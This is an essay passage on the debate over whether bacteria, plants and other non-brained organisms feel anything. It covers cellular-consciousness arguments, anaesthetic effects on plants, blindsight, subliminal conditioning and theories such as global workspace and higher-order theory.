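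Even if a bacterium or a pea did learn by association, Mallatt and his co-authors think this wouldn't show that it feels, because a spinal cord can learn without a brain. In one experiment, researchers cut a rat's spinal cord in the upper chest. They then repeatedly gave its leg a mild shock just before a tail shock that slows the tail's flick away from heat. After this training, the leg shock alone slowed the flick. In another, a spinal cord cut off from the brain learned to hold the leg up for longer, because the leg triggered a shock whenever it drifted down.

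The critics openly adopt the dominant view that the spinal cord is not conscious. A defender of the cellular theory can reject that premise, since the theory implies that every cell in the cord feels something. Still, anyone who treats learning as sufficient evidence of feeling has to accept that there is a second conscious subject in the rear half of a paralysed rat.

Woodruff objects more generally that if sentience is real, does something useful in bacteria and consists of biological mechanisms, we should find it among the mechanisms of chemotaxis. Biologists know these in detail, down to the thirty or so genes that build the motor, and nothing remains for sentience to explain. Robinson and colleagues agree, saying that a bacterium's current state determines its decisions, and that two cells behave differently because of random differences in how much of certain proteins they contain.

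This argument works well against anyone who thinks of sentience as an extra ingredient that steers the cell. But the theory's defenders can say that sentience just is the activity of the whole cell, and Tomasik's and Chalmers's point about brains also applies here: a complete physical account might not mention feeling even where there is some. People knew about their own feelings before they knew about neurons, though, whereas with bacteria we have only the behaviour and the chemistry. If the chemistry explains the behaviour, the behaviour is no longer evidence of feeling, but this doesn't show that bacteria feel nothing.

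Woodruff also argues that if feeling had passed down from bacteria to mammals, there should be genetic continuity like that of the Hox genes, which control the development of body segments in animals from fruit flies to people. The genes for chemotaxis are not widely shared in this way. This objection is weaker, because feeling might depend on other parts of the cell. *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains* (Baluška, Miller and Reber, 2021) emphasises the electrically excitable outer membrane, which bacteria and neurons both have. But Mallatt and colleagues note that electrical signals travel through many animal tissues that don't process information.

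Much of this disagreement arises because Reber and colleagues treat "sentience", "cognition" and "consciousness" as loose synonyms. Both sides accept a broad definition of cognition as taking in, storing and acting on information, so critics can grant that some bacterial behaviour is cognitive and still deny that bacteria feel anything. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio similarly acknowledges what bacteria can do but denies that it expresses "true consciousness". He apparently disagrees with Reber and colleagues about whether bacteria have experiences, so their dispute seems to be about more than labels.

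### Where feeling could begin

Another argument for the cellular theory is that its rivals must explain how feeling began later than life. If birds were the first animals to feel anything, for example, someone would have to explain what made them different from their ancestors, which felt nothing. Reber and colleagues call this the emergentist's dilemma. They complain that most researchers assume that neurons can produce feeling and other cells can't, without identifying the feature of neurons that makes the difference. If feeling began with life, nobody has to find a later starting point. *On the origin of Earth's Universal BioConsciousness*, published in 2026, continues to defend this view and dates the origin of consciousness to about 3.8 billion years ago.

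The researchers who proposed the cellular theory admit that they face a dilemma too, since the first cells arose from chemistry that presumably felt nothing. They think sentience probably comes from close links between the cell's internal skeleton, its membrane and sensors, and its exchange of molecules with its surroundings. They hope that research on the origin of life will show how these links arose.

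But a neuroscientist could equally name some closely linked structures in the brain and leave the explanation to future research. Starting with the first cell does have an advantage, because everyone agrees that the origin of life was a major change, unlike the hatching of the first bird. However, the evolution of nervous systems was also a major change. A panpsychist could also apply the same argument to the first cell. If feeling can't come from things that don't feel, then the molecules that formed that cell must have felt something.

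The authors also point out that later abilities such as flight had precursors in ancient bacteria. But a precursor of flight isn't a small amount of flight. The ancestors of birds had feathers before any of them could fly. Sensing and learning could likewise have been precursors of feeling in creatures that felt nothing.

The main rival account comes from the neuroscientist Todd Feinberg and the biologist Jon Mallatt. *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness* (Taiz, Alkon and colleagues, 2019) bases its case against plant consciousness on this account. Mallatt and colleagues explain that the account assumes an animal has emotions if it can learn an entirely new whole-body action from reward or punishment, as a rat does when it learns to walk to a lever and press it. It also assumes that an animal has conscious images of the world if its nervous system maps its body and surroundings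 using several senses. The same animals meet both criteria: vertebrates, arthropods such as insects and crabs, and cephalopods such as octopuses and squid. The last common ancestor of these groups had no brain, so consciousness would have evolved three times.

The agreement between the tests is weaker evidence than it seems, because animals with complex brains would probably pass both even if neither had anything to do with feeling. The assumptions are also part of the dispute, since someone who thinks that sugar feels good to a bacterium has no reason to accept them. Feinberg now says that sentience emerges from sufficiently complex brains. That view indicates where to expect feeling, but it doesn't explain how neurons produce it, which is what Reber and his co-authors asked.

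The cellular theory relies on the principle that useful traits rarely disappear once they have evolved. Mallatt and his co-authors reply that evolution often removes traits, as it removed the eyes of some cave fish. If the principle held, every cell in the human body would still be conscious. Yet a brain injury can reduce a person's consciousness, while losing a leg, which contains billions of cells, doesn't.

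Reber answered that the body's cells "turned over" some of their consciousness to the nervous system when it evolved, and also kept their own. He called this speculative. Robinson and colleagues add that the nervous system does a great deal unconsciously, including reflexes and the planning of movements, which they think would be impossible if each nerve cell were conscious. Their conclusion is too strong, because a nerve cell might feel something that the person doesn't. But this reply has the same problem as Chalmers's similar suggestion about blindsight, because nothing the person reports could be evidence for or against it.

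### Why ether stops a flytrap

A Venus flytrap that has absorbed enough ether stops reacting to touch and recovers when the ether wears off. The physiologist Claude Bernard described the effect of anaesthetics on plants in 1878 and concluded that plants and animals must share some biological essence that anaesthetics disrupt. Reber and colleagues ask why a plant would be sensitive to compounds that block pain if it felt no pain, and why wounded plants produce anaesthetics of their own.

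Draguhn, Mallatt and Robinson (2020), in *Anesthetics and plants*, answer by distinguishing what anaesthetics do to cells in general from what they do to brains. Ether and similar drugs act on many kinds of ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a membrane. They also disrupt part of the cell's internal skeleton, and they probably affect membranes directly and interfere with the cell's energy supply. Plants depend on all of these. The combined effects on individual cells stop a flytrap from closing, whereas in a human brain they lead to a loss of coordination between regions, and the patient becomes unconscious.

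Anaesthetics affect plants as well as people, but this doesn't show that plants are conscious. Draguhn and his co-authors argue that if an antidepressant changed a plant's biochemistry, few people would infer that the plant had been depressed. Ether interferes with ion channels that plants use for other purposes, much as carbon monoxide interferes with human blood, so a plant doesn't need a special system for detecting anaesthetics to be affected by them.

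Plants also make their own anaesthetics. Robinson and colleagues point out that plants store substances such as morphine, cocaine and nicotine in sealed compartments or specialised cells, and that an animal releases them when it bites through the tissue. By the time the drugs are released, the cells that held them are dead, and walls and plugs protect the living cells nearby. The drugs therefore serve as a defence that affects the animal eating the plant, not as pain relief for the plant.

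Baluška's examples were ethylene and divinyl ether, which stressed plants produce. Draguhn and colleagues replied that ethylene is a hormone that regulates growth and ageing throughout a plant's life, and that divinyl ether is involved in resisting disease. They still thought the idea that plants relieve their own pain might deserve further study. Four years later, two of them, Robinson and Mallatt, co-wrote the paper that calls the idea "demonstrably false". The earlier wording seems fairer because sealed compartments don't explain ethylene, although nothing suggests that ethylene relieves pain.

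*A litmus test for plant consciousness* (2025) notes that researchers have anaesthetised single cells too. Sensitivity to anaesthetics is therefore compatible with the cellular theory, but equally with the view that anaesthetics disturb the membranes of things that feel nothing. The paper also notes that ether stops a plant's overall responses without killing its cells. This more closely resembles a patient under anaesthesia, whose brain cells also survive, though how closely depends on whether a plant has anything like the coordination that the drug disrupts in the brain.

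### Wound signals and nervous systems

Plants send electrical signals when injured. Mallatt and colleagues compare these with the nerve signals that lead to pain. In people, even the slow nerve fibres that carry such signals conduct at between half a metre and two metres a second. The equivalent in plants travels about a millimetre a second and weakens as it goes. After sending one, the plant needs at least ten minutes, and sometimes several hours, before it can send another. This is too slow for a plant to encode information in how often it signals, as a nerve can.

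In conscious brains, signals also pass back and forth between regions. According to the same review, nobody has found electrical signalling of this kind in plants. Legumes come closest, because their roots and shoots exchange messages about how many nodules to grow for their nitrogen-fixing bacteria. But most of these messages are small protein fragments that move through the plant's vessels.

Baluška and some colleagues have proposed that the root tip contains a "brain-like command center", an idea with a precedent in Charles Darwin's work. Taiz and colleagues object that shoot tips, leaves and fruits also control other parts of the plant, so there is no special reason to call the root tip its brain. In a maize root, growth also pushes all the cells out of the proposed brain region about every 4.7 hours, so a stable network could hardly form there. Other defenders of plant consciousness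 accept that plants have no brain and suggest that consciousness arises from interactions throughout the plant.

Taiz and his co-authors consider the likelihood that plants are conscious to be "effectively nil". Their evidence makes it very unlikely that plants have anything like animal pain, but it shows that plants feel nothing only if feeling requires a nervous system. Monica Gagliano, who led the original experiment on learning in peas, said in Mongabay's *Are plants conscious?* (2019) that scientists who accept without question that consciousness comes only from brains risk basing their work on a mistake. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* (2025), which is mainly about whether a revived brain could suffer, calls cellular consciousness speculative and far from proven, but says the absence of neurons is not an entirely convincing reason to dismiss it.

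The critics start with brains because human beings are the one certain case of consciousness, and in people, brain damage can remove experiences and electrical stimulation of the brain can produce them. Robinson and colleagues suggest looking in other organisms for the features that accompany the simplest human experiences. This approach could miss a form of feeling with a completely different basis, but anyone who proposes such a basis needs evidence other than plant behaviour that everyone can explain without assuming that plants feel.

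The 2026 paper *Plant emotion revisited* attributes emotion to plants, in the sense of a process that helps their cells integrate information, but doesn't require this emotion to be conscious. It avoids most of the objections because it doesn't claim that plants feel anything.

Some of the recent argument is about what the botanist Daniel MacDougal meant when he wrote in 1908 that the sensitive plant shows nothing beyond "the most generalized form of consciousness". The historian Sharon Kingsland and Taiz took him to mean only that it responds to stimuli. Two replies from 2024, *Plant intelligence dux* and *Matthew 7:3*, accuse them of reading this into his words. The replies may well be right about MacDougal, but his opinion is not evidence that plants feel.

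### Selection with nothing felt

A complete biological account of a bacterium or a sapling would describe its structure (its parts and their arrangement) and its function (what the parts do to one another). Chalmers argues that no such account can establish that the organism feels anything, because we can conceive of everything the account describes happening without feeling.

His best-known example is the philosophical zombie, a creature physically identical to a person that has no experience at all. It winces when it burns its hand and says that the burn hurts, but there is nothing it is like to be the zombie. The argument has three steps:

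1. We can coherently conceive of a world that is physically identical to ours but contains no experience.
2. If we can coherently conceive of such a world, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, experience is something over and above the physical.

The first step is hard to judge in the case of people, because a contradiction might be hidden in the complexity of a brain. It seems easy to judge for *E. coli*, because most biologists think that actual bacteria feel nothing, and nobody has found a contradiction in that view.

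Many materialists reject the second step. It once seemed conceivable that water was not H₂O, but given what chemists have discovered, nothing could be water without being H₂O. Feeling might likewise be identical to some activity of cells, even if we could never work this out by thinking about the concepts. Chalmers replies that someone who imagines water without H₂O is really imagining another liquid that looks and tastes like water. But anything that feels exactly like pain *is* pain, so there is no lookalike of pain to imagine instead.

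Whoever is right about this, a description of how cells select doesn't show that they feel, even if feeling is identical to something cells do. The conceivability argument is therefore an objection to inferring feeling from selection, and it leaves open whether cells feel. Chalmers allows that a law of nature might give experiences to thermostats. A defender of the cellular theory could propose that the law applies to living cells instead, but someone else could propose that it applies only to brains. The behavior of bacteria would fit both proposals, because a bacterium without feeling would behave in exactly the same way.

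### If no further fact is left over

Dennett and the philosopher Keith Frankish think that a complete account of structure and function leaves nothing out. Frankish calls this position illusionism. He accepts that people have pains and perceptions, in the sense of brain states that carry information, hold their attention and affect what they do, but he denies that these states also have a private quality that science would miss. He thinks people believe in this quality because the brain represents its own activity in a simplified and misleading way. Dennett compares this with the icons on a computer screen. A blue folder icon helps someone find a file, although nothing inside the computer is blue or shaped like a folder.

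On this view, a zombie would be convinced that it had private qualities for the same reasons we are, and our grounds for believing it are no better than the zombie's. The usual objection is that an illusion of pain would itself hurt. Illusionists answer that a pain can seem to have a private quality without having one, because "seeming" is only the brain's representation or judgment. Many philosophers find this unbelievable. Illusionists reply that a powerful illusion should be hard to disbelieve, which is fair but isn't evidence that the illusion exists.

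If illusionism is true, neither cells nor people have private qualities, so the claim that cells feel needs a new interpretation. If it means that cells are in states with the right kinds of effects, we have to decide which effects count.

One possibility is to require the illusion itself, so that a system has feelings only if it represents its own states as having special qualities. *E. coli* keeps a chemical record of how much sugar there was a few seconds ago, but nothing in the cell represents that record as pleasant or as a private experience. By this standard, bacteria would have no feelings even in this reduced sense.

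In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Dennett asked what sentience adds to mere sensitivity, such as photographic film's sensitivity to light, and proposed as a conservative hypothesis that it adds nothing special. Sentience would then come in every grade, from the simplest reactions to human life. The argument from selection reaches a similar conclusion, but Dennett's hypothesis doesn't imply that a bacterium has an inner life that a description of its chemistry would leave out. Reber and colleagues say their dispute with Dennett is largely a matter of labels. His hypothesis would make that true, but they would have to give up the felt experience they want to attribute to cells.

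### Metabolism and the possibility of feeling

Other philosophers accept that feeling is real and closely connected with life, but don't conclude that every cell has it. Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), tries to explain the connection in stages. Physical processes make living activity possible, living activity is the basis for simple forms of cognition, and experience arises from cognition in something with a metabolism. He thinks working through each link changes how the gap between matter and experience looks.

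The physical details matter in this approach. A cell's molecules constantly jostle one another in water, and metabolism works by biasing this random motion, so a cell is very different from a machine whose parts move only when something drives them. When people imagine a zombie, they tend to picture its behaviour but not its inner workings, and a clearer picture of those workings might make the zombie less convincing. But it wouldn't remove the problem, because we could still ask at each stage why anything is felt.

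On Godfrey-Smith's account, a bacterium has the foundation for experience, but not necessarily experience itself. His account also offers a reason to treat the bacterium differently from the thermostat chip, which has no metabolism. But that reason holds only if metabolism contributes something to experience that a chip couldn't get in another way, and Seth's argument has the same difficulty.

Evan Thompson, who developed the idea of sense-making with Varela, is more willing to consider that all living things feel. In *Mind in Life* (2007), he thought it unlikely that a single cell's self-production was enough to give it a felt perspective. In *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2022), he asks whether the view of life as sense-making supports biopsychism, the claim that all living things are sentient, which he treats as an open possibility.

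Thompson can therefore say that the maple sapling makes sense of the deer's bite without deciding whether the bite feels like anything to the tree. Leaving the question open doesn't make the two answers equally likely. No known response of the sapling needs feeling to explain it, so the case that it feels anything depends almost entirely on how closely feeling is connected to being alive.

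## The objection that experience requires awareness

People are the only selectors that can tell an experimenter what they experienced. If they sometimes choose, steer or learn without experiencing what guides them, then selection isn't enough for experience. Some theorists think these cases lack awareness, meaning access to one's own states, and that experience requires it. This requirement would probably exclude bacteria and trees.

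The human evidence is limited because researchers usually find out whether people experienced something by asking them, and answering requires awareness. When awareness is absent, researchers will therefore count experience as absent too, even if the person did experience something. Such experiments can show that people do things without being able to report what guided them, but a further argument is needed to conclude that they felt nothing.

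### A walk down a corridor

TN, a doctor, had two strokes about a month apart that destroyed the visual cortex on both sides of his brain, although his eyes still worked. *Looming sensitive cortical regions without V1 input* describes a test of his sight in which small white circles, some steady and some flickering, appeared for about a third of a second at 64 positions on a screen. TN couldn't report any of them. He uses a cane and behaves like a blind person in everyday life.

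The neuroscientist Beatrice de Gelder and her colleagues tested what TN could still do by asking him to walk without his cane down a corridor where they had put barriers (*Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex*, 2008). According to Yong's *Blind man navigates obstacle course perfectly with no visual awareness* (2008), the barriers were bins, boxes and tripods, and TN got round all of them without touching one. A researcher walked behind him in case he fell. A Hanover College teaching page on the case adds that the researchers had told TN the corridor was empty, in which case he wasn't trying to avoid anything.

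De Gelder thought it very unlikely that TN was finding his way by listening for echoes, as some blind people do, because neither he nor the person behind him made enough noise, and people can't detect small objects by echo anyway. In a simpler visual test, TN could always tell whether a metre-long rod on the wall was horizontal, vertical or diagonal, and he could distinguish any two angles at least about 25 degrees apart. But he did no better than chance at saying whether pictures of faces and bodies were upside down.

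Most blindsight experiments force the patient to guess. *Unconscious knowledge* points out that walking round obstacles is more interesting as behaviour, because the patient takes the detour without being made to choose. This makes TN more like a swimming bacterium than like someone answering questions in a laboratory. He still isn't an example of Block's superblindsight, since nothing suggests that knowledge of the boxes came into his mind.

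This evidence comes from one man walking down one corridor. The tests of his blindness used tiny circles shown briefly, whereas a bin is large, stays where it is and fills more of the view as you approach it. TN could have had a slight experience of the bin even if he had none of the circles. It would help to know what he would have said if someone had stopped him in front of a box and asked whether anything was there.

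### Learning from cues that nobody saw

Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008), in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, tested whether people could learn from rewards without seeing the symbols that predicted them. They flashed an abstract symbol for 33 or 50 milliseconds between two patterned images that masked it. The person then chose between a safe response, which won nothing, and a risky one, which won £1, lost £1 or made no difference, depending on the symbol. Since nobody could see the symbols, the researchers told people to follow their intuition.

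The 20 participants did three sessions of 120 trials, with new symbols each time. By the end they were choosing correctly 63 per cent of the time, and they won £7.50 on average in a task where guessing would have won nothing. When the researchers later showed them the symbols unmasked, they preferred the ones that had won them money, though they said they had never seen any of them.

A simple rule predicted both their choices and some of their brain activity. Each symbol has a value *V*, which starts at zero. After a risky response with outcome *r*, the rule updates the value:

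new *V* = *V* + α(*r* − *V*)

The difference between *r* and *V* is the prediction error, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. If α is 0.2, the value of a symbol that keeps winning £1 rises from 0 to 0.20, then 0.36, then 0.49. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that deals with reward, rose and fell with these values and errors. The rule requires only one running number per symbol and no understanding of the task, so it isn't much more demanding than the record of past sugar that a bacterium keeps on its receptors.

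To check that the symbols were invisible, Pessiglione and colleagues showed people pairs of masked symbols and asked whether the two differed. On average they were right 48 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. This is good evidence about the group, but the test could easily have missed slight awareness in a few individuals, because a person had to get 71 of the 120 pairs right to count as doing better than chance. The researchers also excluded two people who could describe parts of the symbols, both of whom had won unusually large amounts. Among those who remained, people who scored higher on the test tended to win slightly more. The correlation was only 0.26, but with 20 people it would have needed to be about 0.44 to count as significant.

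Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, also found learning from unseen cues, provided people were attending to the place where the cue appeared. Most later experiments have not found such learning. Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, first ran a more sensitive version of the original task. In a second experiment, they made the cue, action and reward overlap in time and replaced the money with a primary reward, which people like without having to learn its value. They also hid the cues by a different method, using rapidly changing patterns to keep them out of awareness. Both experiments produced positive evidence that people didn't learn, rather than merely failing to find evidence that they did.

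In a follow-up with stricter checks, *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* (2022), Skora, Livermore and colleagues set the display time separately for each person. On each of 120 trials, they asked whether the hidden symbol was symmetrical and whether the person had any confidence in the answer. They counted a trial as aware if the answer was both correct and confident. They also measured heart rate, because the heart normally slows more after a mistake than after a success. The 27 people in the main analysis learned nothing on the trials without awareness, and their hearts responded the same way to winning and losing. On aware trials, the usual difference appeared.

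The same group has extended the claim. *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding* (Skora, Scott and Jocham) concludes that people must be aware of a cue even to use what they have already learned about it. *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception* (Höhmann, Jocham and Skora, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about habits, which seem the most likely kind of learned behaviour to occur without experience.

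These results are hard to interpret because a cue that nobody notices is usually also a weak cue. When researchers discard the trials on which people answered correctly and confidently, they keep the trials on which the symbol affected the brain least. People may fail to learn on those trials because the brain received too little information, and their lack of awareness may be only another effect of the weak cue.

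*The value of consciousness*, published in November 2025, nevertheless treats the experiments as fairly decisive, and suggests that rewards have to be felt before they can fully control complicated behaviour. This might support the view that animals have feelings, because learning from rewards would then be a sign of experience. It is less useful to someone who attributes feeling to everything that selects, because if people need experience for one kind of selection, that raises the question of whether they can manage simpler kinds without it.

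Conditioned reflexes might be a simpler kind of learning. Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt (2014), in *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination*, showed people two similar stimuli, one of which signalled something unpleasant. The 16 who noticed which one began to sweat slightly when it appeared, and the 18 who didn't notice showed no such change. The startle reflex, however, adapted without this knowledge. Blinking seems to be different, since *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning* tested 166 people and found that most of those who learned to blink at a signal knew what it predicted. The people in both experiments could perceive the signals, even if some didn't know what the signals predicted, so even the startle result isn't a case of learning from something unexperienced.

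Mallatt and colleagues describe work in which rat spinal cords learned, without any brain, to hold up a leg to avoid a shock. This makes it doubtful that all learning from punishment needs awareness, although the cord had only one response to adjust and no cues to tell apart. But verbal reports can't establish whether a spinal cord has feelings. People with a completely severed cord report no feeling below the injury, and they would report none even if the cord there had feelings of its own, because its signals can't reach the parts of the brain that control speech.

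### Seeing, and representing oneself as seeing

Higher-order theory gives one explanation of what TN lacks. Its best-known defender, the philosopher David Rosenthal, starts from the idea that a mental state is conscious only if the person is somehow aware of having it.

Suppose a woman looks at a vertical line. Light from the line puts her visual system into a state that carries the information that a vertical line is in front of her. This state can guide her hand, or a guess, by itself. A second state then represents her as being in the first, as if she were thinking "I am seeing a vertical line". According to the theory, there is something it is like for her to see the line only once this second state occurs. The thought about seeing doesn't have to be conscious itself. If it did, she would need another thought about it, and so on without end. In blindsight, the visual state occurs without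 the thought about it.

A bacterium seems to fail this requirement, even though part of it responds to the cell's internal state as well as to sugar. The enzyme that removes tags from its receptors speeds up when the cell's own signalling becomes more active. But a boiler's safety valve also responds to the boiler's internal state, and it doesn't represent the boiler as being under pressure. Similarly, a sapling's leaves react to a wound signal from elsewhere in the tree, but nothing in the tree represents the tree as sensing damage.

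The thermostat program comes closer, or could if a programmer added a line that stores the sentence "I am now sensing cold" whenever the reading falls below 19 degrees. The program would then have a fairly accurate representation of one of its own states. Almost nobody would conclude that it had begun to feel cold, so higher-order theorists need to say which self-representations count. They might require the system to have a concept of seeing or feeling, or to use the representation in further thought. But stricter requirements make it harder for babies and most animals to qualify as having experiences.

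Mistaken representations also pose a difficulty. Suppose a man's brain represents him as being in pain when the state that usually carries information about injury is absent. If he feels pain anyway, the feeling comes entirely from the representation, and not from the state it is supposed to make conscious. If he doesn't, the representation isn't enough to make him feel pain. Rosenthal accepts that the man would feel pain. Critics find this odd, because representing a thing doesn't normally produce it.

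A defender can answer that pain is a special case. If it seems to someone that he is in pain, then he is suffering, whatever his nerves are doing. This is convincing if "seems" means that it feels that way to him. But the theory started with a brain state that merely represents him as being in pain, and the critic is asking why such a state should feel like anything. One can conceive of the representation without the feeling, just as one can conceive of a zombie, so self-representation doesn't entail feeling any more obviously than selection does. This weakens the claim that awareness produces experience, without restoring the claim that selection does.

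### Broadcasting

Global workspace theory, proposed by the psychologist Bernard Baars, explains awareness by how widely information spreads in the brain. The brain contains many specialised processes working at the same time, such as detecting edges, recognising voices and keeping balance. None of these is conscious by itself. They compete for a workspace with very little room, and only the most important information gets in, usually for a few seconds. The systems for memory, planning and speech can then all use it at once. In the version that neuroscientists have developed, "ignition" is when the winning signal suddenly grows much stronger across a wide network that includes the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead.

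On this theory, information about the boxes in the corridor reached the systems that controlled TN's legs but never got into the workspace. He could therefore walk round a box but could not mention it, remember it or plan around it.

*Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* argues that the workspace theory makes consciousness too passive, since it has information sitting in the workspace with nothing working on it, and that it leaves the detailed mechanism unexplained. This objection is partly about whether the workspace has enough capacity to solve complex problems, so it doesn't support the claim that systems without a workspace have experiences.

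In bacteria, CheY drifts through the whole cell and reaches every motor, which resembles broadcasting, but the motors all respond in the same way, and the cell has no separate systems for memory, planning or communication that could share the information. A wounded plant sends its calcium signal to distant organs that respond in their own ways, so its receivers are a little more varied. But botanists have found no limited space in the plant where different pieces of information compete before one is sent to everything else. The thermostat program has only one reading and uses it for only one purpose.

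In *The Negative Semantic Argument*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers identifies human experience with perceptual information that the brain broadcasts in this way. He gives masked images and the visual information that guides movements as standard examples of perception without experience. Like Dennett and Frankish, he thinks that a complete account of what a mind does leaves nothing out. On this view there is no extra feeling to have, so the question of whether representing a feeling differs from having it does not arise. People who think there is something more, as Nagel does, will say that Carruthers has changed the subject.

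Carruthers is also stricter than most workspace theorists about other creatures. He thinks there is no fact about whether a monkey or a honeybee has experiences, because each resembles humans in only some of the relevant respects. The theory gives no reason to think that *E. coli* has experiences, since it has almost none of the relevant features.

### The adversarial test of 2025

Brain scientists can test some of these claims, but only in things with brains. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) brought together supporters of the two theories and researchers who favoured neither. Both groups agreed in advance what each theory predicted and which results would count against it. The neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data.

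The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to spot particular targets, so most of what they saw required no response. The researchers scanned 120 people with functional MRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. They recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of the other 34.

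Workspace theorists predicted that the prefrontal cortex would carry information about what people were seeing. They expected a burst of activity there when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, with the information stored silently in between. Supporters of integrated information theory expected regions at the back of the brain to carry the information and stay active in synchrony for as long as the picture was shown.

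From electrode recordings at the back of the brain, researchers could tell with over 95 per cent accuracy whether a person was looking at a face or an object, for roughly as long as the picture lasted. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex gave about 70 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50, and only for a few tenths of a second. They carried very little information about which way a face was pointing, although people could see this clearly. The predicted burst of activity at the end of each picture was generally missing. The sustained synchrony that the rival theory predicted at the back of the brain also failed to appear.

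*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, from October 2026, argues that poor measurement can't explain the missing burst, because other areas responded clearly when the pictures vanished and the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the pictures appeared. It also explains that the result is a problem for versions of higher-order theory in which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of what we see, but that the missing details about faces count for much less against versions in which it only makes content from elsewhere conscious. Supporters of the workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data.

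Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they tested where and when each theory expects activity in the brain, not the central idea of either theory. A workspace theorist could give up the second burst, or give the prefrontal cortex a smaller role, and still hold that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it. More important here, every picture was easy to see, so the experiment never compared experience with its absence and couldn't show whether unbroadcast information is felt. Even if the workspace theory turned out to be wrong about people, that wouldn't be evidence that trees feel anything, since most competing theories also require a brain.

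*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test of the theories, planned for monkeys and mice. Using animals may make it easier to study brain activity in detail, but they can't say what they experienced, so researchers will have to infer it from behaviour.

### Faint sight and cautious answers

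TN and other blindsight patients may have poor but conscious vision that they are reluctant to call seeing. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues this in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, using signal detection theory, which separates how well someone detects a signal from how readily they report detecting it.

An invented patient shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the activity in his visual system averages 0 without a light and 1.5 with one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. He is cautious and says "yes, I see a light" only when the activity is above 3, so he says yes to about 7 per cent of the lights. The experimenter then shows a light during one of two intervals and makes him choose which. If he picks the interval with more activity, he will be right about 86 per cent of the time. He seems to see almost nothing and yet guess very well, but both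 results come from the same signal. In a published debate, Phillips and Block discuss this as the "problem of the criterion", which psychologists had already used to question early work on unconscious perception.

Some patients who show signs of blindsight may have weak conscious vision. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, tested a patient called GR. Their first two experiments gave the usual signs of blindsight, but the third suggested that GR's successes came from very poor conscious vision. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, found that another patient, SL, seemed to have unconscious vision or weak conscious vision depending on how they asked her to describe her experience. *The nature of blindsight* mentions patients who do better when they report being "aware" of something than when they report "seeing" it. Some say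 they sense a presence or a movement but nothing visual, so "I saw nothing" may be true and still leave out an experience.

Michel and Lau, in *Is blindsight possible under signal detection theory?* (2021), accept that this may explain some studies and that some patients keep some awareness of certain stimuli. But they argue that in other cases patients are clearly less aware than they should be, given how well they can tell things apart. They add that a change in someone's readiness to say "yes" can itself be a change in how things look to him. A person with normal sight who gets 86 per cent right in a test with a dim light usually says he saw something. If a patient gets the same score and says he saw nothing, brain damage seems to have affected his experience more than his ability.

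TN's case is difficult for both sides. If he had useful sight, it is strange that he went on using a cane. But people ignore abilities they don't trust, and he had no way of knowing how good his ability was until someone asked him to walk down the corridor without help.

In a second paper, *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis* (2021), Phillips goes further and argues that we should assume all perception is conscious until someone shows otherwise. By contrast, *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* holds that the ability to tell things apart does not prove experience, because machines and lower animals have this ability without apparent experience. That is a reasonable starting point for psychologists, but it can't be used against someone who thinks that machines and lower animals do have a little experience, because it assumes that they don't.

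Blood pressure control is a better example for the objection. Sensors in the arteries of your neck detect the pressure, and your brainstem constantly adjusts your heart rate in response. This is a decision in the thin sense. You don't have a faint experience of the pressure that you are too cautious to report, and wording the question differently wouldn't reveal one. Even if Phillips is right about every blindsight patient, people still make many selections that they don't experience. A defender of the link between selecting and feeling has to say that something other than the person feels them.

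### Experience that speech cannot reach

Tomasik thinks we call a brain process unconscious when the part of us that talks has no access to it, although the process may be conscious in its own alien way.

He considers dreamless sleep as a counterexample, since it seems to show us from the inside what having no experience is like. He answers that smaller systems in the sleeping brain may still be conscious to themselves, or that the whole person may have experiences but form no memory of them, just as people forget most of their dreams. He suggests checking whether the brain actively suppresses memory during this kind of sleep, but admits that he has no data and that the idea may be unlikely.

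Researchers can at least investigate the suggestion that people have experiences and then forget them. They can wake people at different moments and immediately ask what was going through their minds. If people report experiences then but have lost them ten minutes later, forgetting is a good explanation. But this method can only recover experiences that belonged to the person who wakes up, not any that might belong solely to a process in the brainstem.

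Reconnecting a hidden process to the rest of the brain wouldn't settle the matter either. Suppose surgeons could restore the link between TN's guidance system and his speech, and he then said he could see the boxes. The experience might have been there all along, or it might have begun when they restored the link. Block's example of someone who notices a drill at noon has the same ambiguity, even though that person's brain is intact.

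Another approach is to find a feature of brain activity that is present whenever people report an experience and absent whenever they deny one, then look for it in the hidden process. But the researchers would have used reports to find the feature, so it might be required for experience or only for reporting. Ferrante and colleagues reduced this problem by showing people many pictures that called for no response, but the participants could still have described any of them if someone had asked.

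The most promising evidence would come from a hidden system with its own way of communicating. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres that connect the two halves of the brain. If an experimenter then flashes a picture to the half that doesn't control speech, the patient may say he saw nothing while picking out the matching object with his left hand. The silent half can do this with many objects and can follow simple instructions. Many people conclude that it has experiences the speaking half can't report, and this is a precedent for Tomasik's idea.

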